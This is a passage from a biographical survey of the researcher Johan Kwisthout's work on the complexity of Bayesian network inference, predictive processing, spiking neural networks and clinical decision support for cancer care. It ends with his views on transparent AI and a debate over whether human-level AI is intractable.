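One such answer is of little use, but a majority vote over about 920 runs is enough for 99% certainty if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.001, about 9.2 million runs are enough. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, which only affects the time for each run.

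Observations make the problem harder because the simplest sampling method discards every sample that does not match them. The probability of the observations therefore has to be a parameter too. If sixteen independent findings each occur in half of all cases, only about one sample in 65,536 will match them all. This helps to explain why sampling can work well for one question and fail for another on the same network.

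Donselaar also linked the problem to the open question in complexity theory of whether every problem that a fast algorithm can solve reliably with random bits also has a fast algorithm without them. Most theorists expect that the answer is yes. He proved that it is yes if and only if a fast algorithm without random bits can approximate the probability of an event in a Bayesian network to within any chosen ε.

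Another NWO project, planned for 2022 to 2026, approximates inference in a different way. It translates inference into a weighted count of the solutions of a logical formula, and estimates that count with a technique called hashing. On his page *Research Interests*, Kwisthout notes that existing counting techniques do not yet suit the formulas that Bayesian networks produce.

### Vague and detailed predictions

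In 2020, Kwisthout and van Rooij analysed how much computing time predictive processing would require. Their 2017 paper with the psychologist Harold Bekkering concerned the content of the predictions. *To be precise, the details don't matter*, a poster of the same work (Kwisthout, Bekkering and van Rooij, 2015), distinguishes a prediction's precision (how certain it is) from its level of detail.

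Suppose someone reaches into a bag and expects an apple with probability 0.4, a pear with 0.3, a cup with 0.2 and a bowl with 0.1. The best detailed prediction, "an apple", is right 40% of the time, while the vaguer "a piece of fruit" is right 70% of the time. But a correct prediction is less informative if it was likely to be correct. Its information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability. Finding an apple gives 1.32 bits, whereas learning only that the object is a piece of fruit gives 0.51.

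A brain could therefore reduce its prediction errors by making less detailed predictions. In the extreme case it would predict only "some object", which is always right but gives no information. A theory in which the brain minimises prediction error also has to explain how the brain chooses the level of detail. The example shows why there is a trade-off between accuracy and detail, but experiments would have to establish how people make it.

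### Learning something new

Predictive processing also has to explain where the brain's model comes from. In *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision* (2022), Danaja Rutar, Erwin de Wolff, van Rooij and Kwisthout argued that existing accounts of how the model's structure changes are insufficient. Updating by Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the possibilities a model already contains. If a doctor's model has no variable for a newly discovered disease, seeing more patients won't make that disease more probable. The doctor has to revise the model, for instance by adding a variable, adding a value to an existing one or making one variable depend on another.

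Other researchers had suggested that the brain starts with too many parameters and removes the unnecessary ones, or that it adds parameters when this makes the observations more probable. The first suggestion moves the problem to an earlier stage, because the learner must already have every parameter it will ever need. The second does not explain where a suitable new variable comes from.

A learner also needs a signal that its model should be revised. *Bursting with Error* (De Wolff, 2017), a thesis that Kwisthout supervised, proposed using unexpectedly high prediction error as that signal. If a daily forecast is supposed to be right 80% of the time, errors on 20% of days are no reason to change the model, but errors on half of all days are.

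Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning*, tried to tell the two kinds of learning apart in an experiment. Thirty participants saw a square or a diamond and predicted whether a striped pattern would tilt left or right. In the first 200 trials, each shape was followed by the same tilt 80% of the time. A tone sounded in half of the trials but was irrelevant to the tilt. In the next 200 trials, the tone reversed the rule, so a square that was usually followed by a left tilt was now usually followed by a right tilt if the tone sounded. The participants knew that something would change, but not what.

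The researchers expected participants to improve gradually in the first phase, as they adjusted probabilities, and suddenly in the second, when they realised that the tone mattered. They also measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when feedback is informative, and expected this response to fall gradually in the first phase and abruptly in the second.

The two phases differed in the opposite direction, with participants learning more gradually in the second phase. Rutar and colleagues suggested that they may have built and compared several models at the start and later only had to adjust the probabilities in the one they had chosen.

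This explanation was proposed after the result was known and needs a new test. The second rule was also more complicated, since participants had to combine shape and tone, and it always followed the first, so difficulty or practice could have affected the speed of learning. The experiment therefore does not show that researchers can tell which kind of learning is taking place from whether improvement is sudden or gradual.

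The pupil measure is also harder to interpret than it first seemed. In a later study without Kwisthout, *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*, Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the direction of the relation between pupil size and information gain depends on whether average uncertainty rises or falls over the trials.

### A complexity theory for spiking networks

In an ordinary computer, data constantly travel between memory and processor, which takes time and energy. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, instead store information and compute with it in the same place, using a network of artificial neurons that send each other brief signals called spikes. A neuron needs little energy when it is not spiking.

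The standard theory of computation measures time and memory but not energy. It also separates the program from its input, while a spiking network can hold both in its connections. Kwisthout and Donselaar (2020), in *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a theory that counts time steps, neurons and spikes, using the number of spikes to measure energy.

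Each neuron in their model has a voltage, which leaks away over time and rises or falls with incoming spikes. The neuron fires a spike when the voltage reaches a threshold. Because the voltage leaks, the timing of spikes can carry information. Suppose the threshold is 1, half of the voltage leaks away in each time step and every incoming spike adds 0.7. One spike is not enough to make the neuron fire, but a second spike in the next step brings the voltage to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. If the second spike comes one step later, the voltage reaches only 0.875.

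To solve a problem in this model, an ordinary computer first builds a network for the given input. The network then gives the answer by firing either an "accept" or a "reject" neuron. A complexity class consists of all problems solvable within given limits on both stages. Without a limit on the first stage, the computer could solve the whole problem itself and build a trivial network that only outputs the result.

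Kwisthout and Donselaar proved that if both stages take polynomial time, such a system can solve exactly the problems in P. The computer can only build a network of polynomial size in that time, and an ordinary computer can simulate this network neuron by neuron and step by step. Neuromorphic hardware therefore does not make intractable inference tractable.

Brain-inspired hardware could save energy. Simulating 1,000 neurons for 1,000 steps takes a million updates, but if the neurons fire only 5,000 times in total, the energy use in the model is 5,000. This abstract measure leaves out the energy that the ordinary computer uses to build the network. Measurements on a real chip would have to confirm the saving.

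The paper also identified complete problems for the new classes, meaning the hardest problems in each. It left open whether a larger energy budget always makes more problems solvable, as a larger time budget does for ordinary computers. The theory did not yet cover networks that learn by changing their connections, or how to spread the resources used to build a network over repeated use.

Kwisthout and his students have since designed spiking algorithms for specific tasks, including finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all points in a graph (2024). A grant from Intel supports work on running such algorithms on Loihi, as part of a project planned to last until 2028.

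### Computing with correlated random bits

Kwisthout's newest hardware projects concern the random bits that sampling requires. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used sampling method, moves randomly between the states of a model, visiting more probable states more often. Large simulations, such as those of the climate, need enormous numbers of random bits for this.

Tiny magnetic structures could supply these bits quickly and with little energy. *Efficient Spintronic Stochastic In-Sensor Computing Modules* (2026), by researchers outside Kwisthout's group, describes one such structure, the magnetic tunnel junction. But magnetic bits packed closely together disturb each other, so they are no longer independent.

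Such correlations can cause errors. In stochastic computing, a stream of random bits represents a number by its share of ones. If two independent streams are each half ones, both have a one at the same moment a quarter of the time, which is the correct product of 0.5 and 0.5. If the streams are identical, the result is 0.5 instead. *TranSC* (2026), another outside paper, lists the wrong correlation between streams as one of three main sources of error. It also notes that designers sometimes create correlated streams on purpose by using one random source for both.

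Kwisthout wants to use the correlations that the hardware produces anyway. Suppose two neighbouring regions in a climate model are either both wet or both dry 80% of the time. Two independent random bits agree only half the time, so a program needs extra computation to produce the right pattern. Two magnetic bits that naturally agree 80% of the time would supply it directly. But the correlations in the hardware have to match those in the model, or the algorithm has to correct for the difference. Kwisthout's group plans to use the independence between some of a model's variables, which its graph describes, to reduce the number of fully independent random bits needed.

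Two grants fund this work from 2024 to 2028. An NWO grant for emerging technologies went to a consortium led by the physicist Johan Mentink, with Kwisthout as a co-applicant, and includes money for three doctoral students. Kwisthout also received an AINed XS Europa grant. The projects are developing algorithms for dense, energy-efficient magnetic hardware that Kwisthout expects to become available, so any energy saving is still a prediction.

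## Professorship, teaching, cancer-care research and statements on AI

The energy-saving hardware is still some way off. Kwisthout's largest grants are for a more immediate use of Bayesian networks, helping cancer patients and their doctors choose a treatment.

Kwisthout became an associate professor at Radboud University in 2020 and a full professor on 1 January 2024. He holds the chair in Probabilistic Graphical Models and leads the research group of the same name at the Donders Institute. He has also directed the university's AI degree programme since 2020, after coordinating the master's for four years. His published CV, which runs to March 2026, lists no later change of post.

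### Teaching and supervision

In the academic year 2023–24, according to his Radboud University teaching page, Kwisthout co-taught the first-year introduction to AI and a second-year course on AI principles and techniques, which he had taught since 2014. He had also taught neuromorphic computing in the master's programme since 2019. His earlier courses covered robotics, knowledge representation and the theory of cognitive agents. He and Cassio de Campos gave conference tutorials on the complexity of Bayesian networks in Amsterdam in 2015 and Lugano in 2016.

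Two of his doctoral candidates had graduated by then. Maria Otworowska, whom he supervised with van Rooij, received her doctorate in October 2018, and Danaja Rutar, whom he supervised with Sabine Hunnius, in February 2022. The page lists Erwin de Wolff, whose project on changes to the structure of mental models ran from 2020 to 2023, as a former candidate without a graduation date. Six others were still working on their doctorates: Nils Donselaar, Andi Lin, Arne Diehl, Nadia Moss, Constantin Borker and Eva Tzu Ching Lai. Hans Bodlaender, one of Kwisthout's own thesis supervisors, co-supervised Donselaar and Lin. Kwisthout's public pages give no graduation date for any of the six.

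He had also supervised or co-supervised more than forty master's students, many of whom did their projects outside the university, at hosts including Philips, the research organisation TNO, a bank, a broadcaster, a game developer, a hospital and a pet food maker. Few of these projects had much to do with complexity theory. Some of his bachelor's students worked on topics closer to his own research, including three who wrote theses in 2022 on his method for justifying a diagnosis.

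### The oncology consortium

The cancer research began shortly before the Covid pandemic, when Kwisthout co-supervised a student with a researcher at the Netherlands Comprehensive Cancer Organisation. The two supervisors wanted to do more on the subject and brought in others, which led to Personalised Care in Oncology (PersOn), a programme that Kwisthout leads and that runs from September 2023 to August 2028. NWO contributed €3,255,500. The total budget is about €4.5 million, including €1.3 million from partners, according to Radboud University's *NWO Perspectief grant for research on AI in cancer treatment*. It pays for fourteen doctoral and postdoctoral positions.

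The programme develops clinical decision support systems, which combine a statistical model with a patient's data to inform a medical choice. On his research page at Radboud University, Kwisthout says existing systems explain their advice poorly, do not change as knowledge changes, and fit badly into the way clinics work. He also thinks cancer care follows standard protocols too closely and gives too little attention to the quality of life a patient expects during and after treatment.

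The 26 partners include university hospitals, the Netherlands Cancer Institute, several universities, a health insurer and the federation of Dutch cancer patients' organisations. They also include companies such as ChipSoft, which supplies hospital software, and Hugin Expert, which makes software for Bayesian networks. Kwisthout had never led such a large group. In Radboud University's *Using Artificial Intelligence to choose the best cancer treatment*, he described his main task as making sure the fundamental research, the medical application and the commercial partners come together.

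Public descriptions of the programme differ on what the software should do. Holland High Tech's grant announcement, *PersOn* (2023), describes doctor and patient choosing the path most likely to give the highest quality of life. Kwisthout says the systems will never recommend one best treatment and will only give the chances of remission, complications and survival.

An invented example shows why he leaves the last step to people. Suppose surgery leaves a 10% chance that the cancer returns and a 30% chance of lasting nerve damage, while radiotherapy leaves chances of 20% and 5%. Surgery then lowers the risk of the cancer returning by 10 percentage points but raises the risk of nerve damage by 25. It is the better choice only if the patient considers nerve damage less than 0.4 times as bad as a return of the cancer. A program could do this sum, but only after the patient had put a number on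 how bad one outcome is compared with the other, which few people can do.

Even if the program makes no recommendation, somebody has to decide which outcomes it shows. Kwisthout told the organ-exchange organisation Eurotransplant, in its *Diagnosing with Data*, that a 7% chance of spread to the lymph nodes means little to a patient by itself. Whether the patient will still be able to ride a bike may matter more. Hospitals have decades of survival data to build a model from, but presumably much less data on which patients can still cycle.

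When the grant was awarded, Kwisthout expected prototypes in five years and use in hospitals in eight to ten, which would mean the early 2030s. In 2025 he said the models were being tested and prepared for authorisation. The consortium's project page and his interviews do not yet include results from patients.

### MAP-independence

A doctor is unlikely to accept a diagnosis just because a program found it the most probable. In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout (2022) proposed that the program also tell the doctor which missing facts could change the diagnosis.

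A MAP explanation does not show which of the unobserved intermediate variables mattered. Kwisthout calls an explanation MAP-independent of such a variable if it would remain the most probable explanation whatever the variable's value, and MAP-dependent on the variable otherwise.

His numbers fit a simple medical case. A patient with a fever has either a bacterial or a viral infection, and a blood test that has not been done yet would come out positive with probability 0.6. The probability of a bacterial infection is 0.6 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. Without the test it is

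0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

so the best explanation is a viral infection, with probability 0.52. But a positive result, which is the more likely one, would change the diagnosis to bacterial. The diagnosis is MAP-dependent on the test, and a doctor who knows this may want to order it first.

If a positive result instead raised the probability of a bacterial infection only to 0.45, the test would still be informative, but a viral infection would remain more probable whatever the result, so the diagnosis would be MAP-independent of the test. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had proposed an older criterion, conditional independence, under which a variable is irrelevant only if observing it would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the test would count as relevant. Kwisthout considered this criterion too strict for justifying a diagnosis, because it would give the doctor a long list of variables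 that make no difference to the conclusion.

Checking missing facts one at a time can overlook combinations of them. In a second example, the blood test is positive with probability 0.6 and an X-ray is independently abnormal with probability 0.4. The numbers are again Kwisthout's, with medical labels added.

| Blood test | X-ray | Probability of bacterial infection |
|---|---|---|
| positive | abnormal | 0.6 |
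| positive | normal | 0.3 |
| negative | abnormal | 0.2 |
| negative | normal | 0.3 |

The probability is 0.42 if the doctor learns only that the blood test is positive, and 0.44 if the doctor learns only that the X-ray is abnormal. Neither result alone changes the viral diagnosis, but the two together do. Kwisthout therefore calls the diagnosis weakly MAP-independent of the two tests, and would call it strongly MAP-independent if no combination of results changed it.

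The strong version takes far more computation. With thirty missing two-valued tests, checking them one at a time requires 60 MAP computations, while checking every combination requires more than a billion. Kwisthout proved that a version of the strong problem is co-NP^PP-complete, as is checking a network for monotonicity. His proof uses the same encoding of logical formulas as his work on tuning.

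The theorem concerns the slightly different question of whether the joint probability of the given explanation and the observations stays above one fixed threshold for every combination of test results. Kwisthout pointed out that this is not always equivalent to the explanation staying the best. In his example, a test has two equally likely results. The leading diagnosis has probability 0.56 after one result and 0.44 after the other, and the runner-up has 0.44 and 0.40. The leading diagnosis is more probable both times, but if a threshold is low enough for it to pass after the second result, the runner-up nearly reaches or passes that threshold after the first.

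Finding the largest set of variables that could not change the explanation is probably harder still. Kwisthout expected this but could not prove it despite "substantial effort".

Checking a single missing test is tractable whenever finding the MAP explanation is. Checking a set of tests is tractable if the set is small, there are few variables to explain, each variable has few values, and the network has low treewidth. Kwisthout thought checking one or a few variables might be enough in practice. That seems reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to order one more test, but checking each test separately would miss the combination in the table.

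MAP-independence has several limits as an explanation. It gives a yes-or-no answer, so a test result with a 0.1% chance counts as much as one with a 60% chance if either would change the diagnosis. Arthur Choi and colleagues had already defined a finer measure in 2012, the probability that a decision would stay the same if the missing facts were known. In the first example above, this is 0.4, the chance of a negative blood test. Two of the three 2022 bachelor's theses, by Merlijn van Elteren and Luuk Jacobs, looked at other ways to grade the effect, and Simon Janssen's looked at which test to do next.

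The method also misses changes that leave the order of the diagnoses intact. In the modified example, a viral infection has probability 0.55 after a positive test and 0.70 after a negative one. A doctor might well prescribe antibiotics in the first case and not in the second, since treatment decisions rarely depend on whether a probability is above 50%. MAP-independence would still classify the test as irrelevant. The method also covers only what the doctor does not know, so it does not explain how the patient's actual symptoms led to the diagnosis. Kwisthout left that to later work.

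He also left open whether MAP-independence, though precisely defined, helps anyone. He wrote that researchers should test it in a real decision support system to find out whether users understand and appreciate the advice better.

### Legal approval

Hospitals may use only approved medical programs, but approval procedures cannot keep up with changes in medical knowledge. In Radboud University's *Should we use AI to help cancer patients?*, Kwisthout asked whether a model must go through the whole legal and ethical process again after every minor change. He wants to show which parts of a model have changed, so that people can judge whether the changes affect its reliability.

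Bayesian networks are well suited to this because a new study may change only one table. But a small change in a table can have a large effect on the output, as with the false-positive rate in the disease-test example. A regulator would therefore need to know which entries changed and how those changes affect the answers. Kwisthout studied such effects in his early work with van der Gaag.

In 2025 Kwisthout received €1,714,500 from AINed, a Dutch investment programme for AI, to study such questions. The money funds a lab on the legal, regulatory and policy aspects of clinical decision support systems. Kwisthout leads the lab, which runs from September 2025 to August 2030. A further grant of €111,500 supports a related project on responsible AI. The lab brings together lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists, including Mehdi Dastani, with whom Kwisthout published on software agents in 2005.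 Its partners are Utrecht University, TNO, Radboud's university hospital and three companies. In March 2026 Kwisthout co-organised "Regulating AI in the Clinic", a week-long workshop at the Lorentz Center.

Radboud University's *ELSA lab* compares AI with an MRI scanner. Doctors trust a scanner partly because manufacturers document how they build it and how it works, but medical AI is much less well documented. Kwisthout thinks the doctor should remain accountable for the decision but also needs a certified system and training in how to use it. He sees the law as an opportunity for AI, because strict rules can make it safe, as they have made aviation safe.

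### His views on AI

When Kwisthout became professor, he contrasted using technology to support people with dealing irresponsibly with "privacy, data, energy, and human labour", according to Radboud University's *Johan Kwisthout appointed professor of Probabilistic Graphical Models*. He developed this view in his inaugural lecture, "Sustainable AI for Decision Support". The university has published a recording of the lecture and an undated summary, *Sustainable AI for decision support*. According to the summary, he proposed judging AI by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which cover working conditions as well as the environment. He was concerned about the ecological footprint of generative AI and wanted AI to serve society's needs instead of advancing technology for its own sake.

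He prefers what he calls white-box models, such as Bayesian networks, which people fill in and can inspect. He called ChatGPT "the epitome of a black box model" that searches the web for an answer, uses a great deal of energy and does not show how it reached its conclusion. The part about searching is imprecise, since a language model computes its answers from what it learned in training and searches the web only if it has a tool for that. His point about energy is plausible for small Bayesian networks. Inference in the fifty-variable network of treewidth 4 takes about 1,600 table entries, while a large language model uses billions of parameters for each word. But the language model can do far more, and Kwisthout gave no measurements comparing the two on the same medical task.

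In the interview on cancer care, Kwisthout said, "Artificial intelligence should never make decisions for patients or doctors". He also wants AI systems to indicate the limits of their knowledge.

One objection to preferring Bayesian networks is that patients need good predictions more than transparent ones. Suppose a Bayesian network identifies 80 of every 100 patients whose cancer will return, and an opaque model identifies 90 with no more false alarms. The Bayesian network's explanations would then have to be valuable enough to justify missing ten more of those patients. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The comparison with the MRI scanner also supports the objection, since few patients or oncologists could explain how a scanner produces its image.

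A Bayesian network may also be less transparent than it looks. Someone can read every table in a network of fifty variables and still not see why it arrives at 0.52. Kwisthout himself wrote in 2022 that for the user the computation of a MAP explanation "is a black box". The philosopher Mieke Boon argued more broadly, in a lecture announced in University of Twente's *UT Philosophy Professor Mieke Boon to give keynote at BNAIC 2026* (2026), that more transparency does not automatically bring understanding, because people still have to interpret any explanation that an AI system gives.

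Building the network also takes work. A variable with ten two-valued parents needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts have to supply the numbers where data are missing. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) belongs to a line of research on reducing this work. Much of a hospital's information about a patient is also in written notes, which a network cannot use until a person or program converts them into values of variables. *Clinical Reasoning over Tabular Data and Text with Bayesian Networks* (2024) addresses this problem.

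Kwisthout's case is stronger for decisions that depend on what a patient values. For these, the patient needs separate probabilities for several outcomes, and a Bayesian network can compute them even if some test results are missing. However, an opaque model could also be trained to predict each outcome. A trial comparing the two on the same patients would be needed to show which leads to better decisions, and Kwisthout does not cite one in his public statements.

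### Human-level AI

Kwisthout has made no known public statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) or on the risk of AI escaping human control. When he says that humans must remain in control, he is talking about medical decisions.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), his former co-author Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued that building human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. Her co-authors on the paper were Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich, but not Kwisthout.

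They describe a learner that receives examples of situations and human behaviour and has to find a program that behaves like a person. The program only has to beat chance by a margin, which may shrink as the situations become larger, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their size. They argue that a fast method for this would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already knew to be intractable. In a talk abstract for MathPsych, van Rooij concluded that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" for human thought.

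*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the proof, partly because a result about learning in general need not hold for learning from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Van Rooij and Kwisthout had themselves defended Bayesian models of the mind by restricting the inputs. A proof that rules out human-level AI would have to show that the problem stays hard for the data people actually produce and the learning methods engineers use.

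The theorem also does not support the headline of a 2024 article in the Dutch trade publication Computable, *Radboud Universiteit ai wordt nooit slimmer dan mens*, which means that AI will never be smarter than people. A system can outperform people at many tasks without reproducing how they behave.

There is little evidence of what Kwisthout thinks of the argument. He and van Rooij were among the four organisers of a Radboud summer school in June 2025 on the social and environmental harms of AI, and the programme, *Summer School Critical AI Literacy*, lists the 2024 paper as reading for a session on resisting AI hype. This shows a shared interest in criticism of the AI industry, but not that he agrees with the paper. That month, van Rooij, Blokpoel and others published an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asking Dutch universities to ban AI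 in student assignments and to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. Kwisthout is not among the initiators named in the letter.
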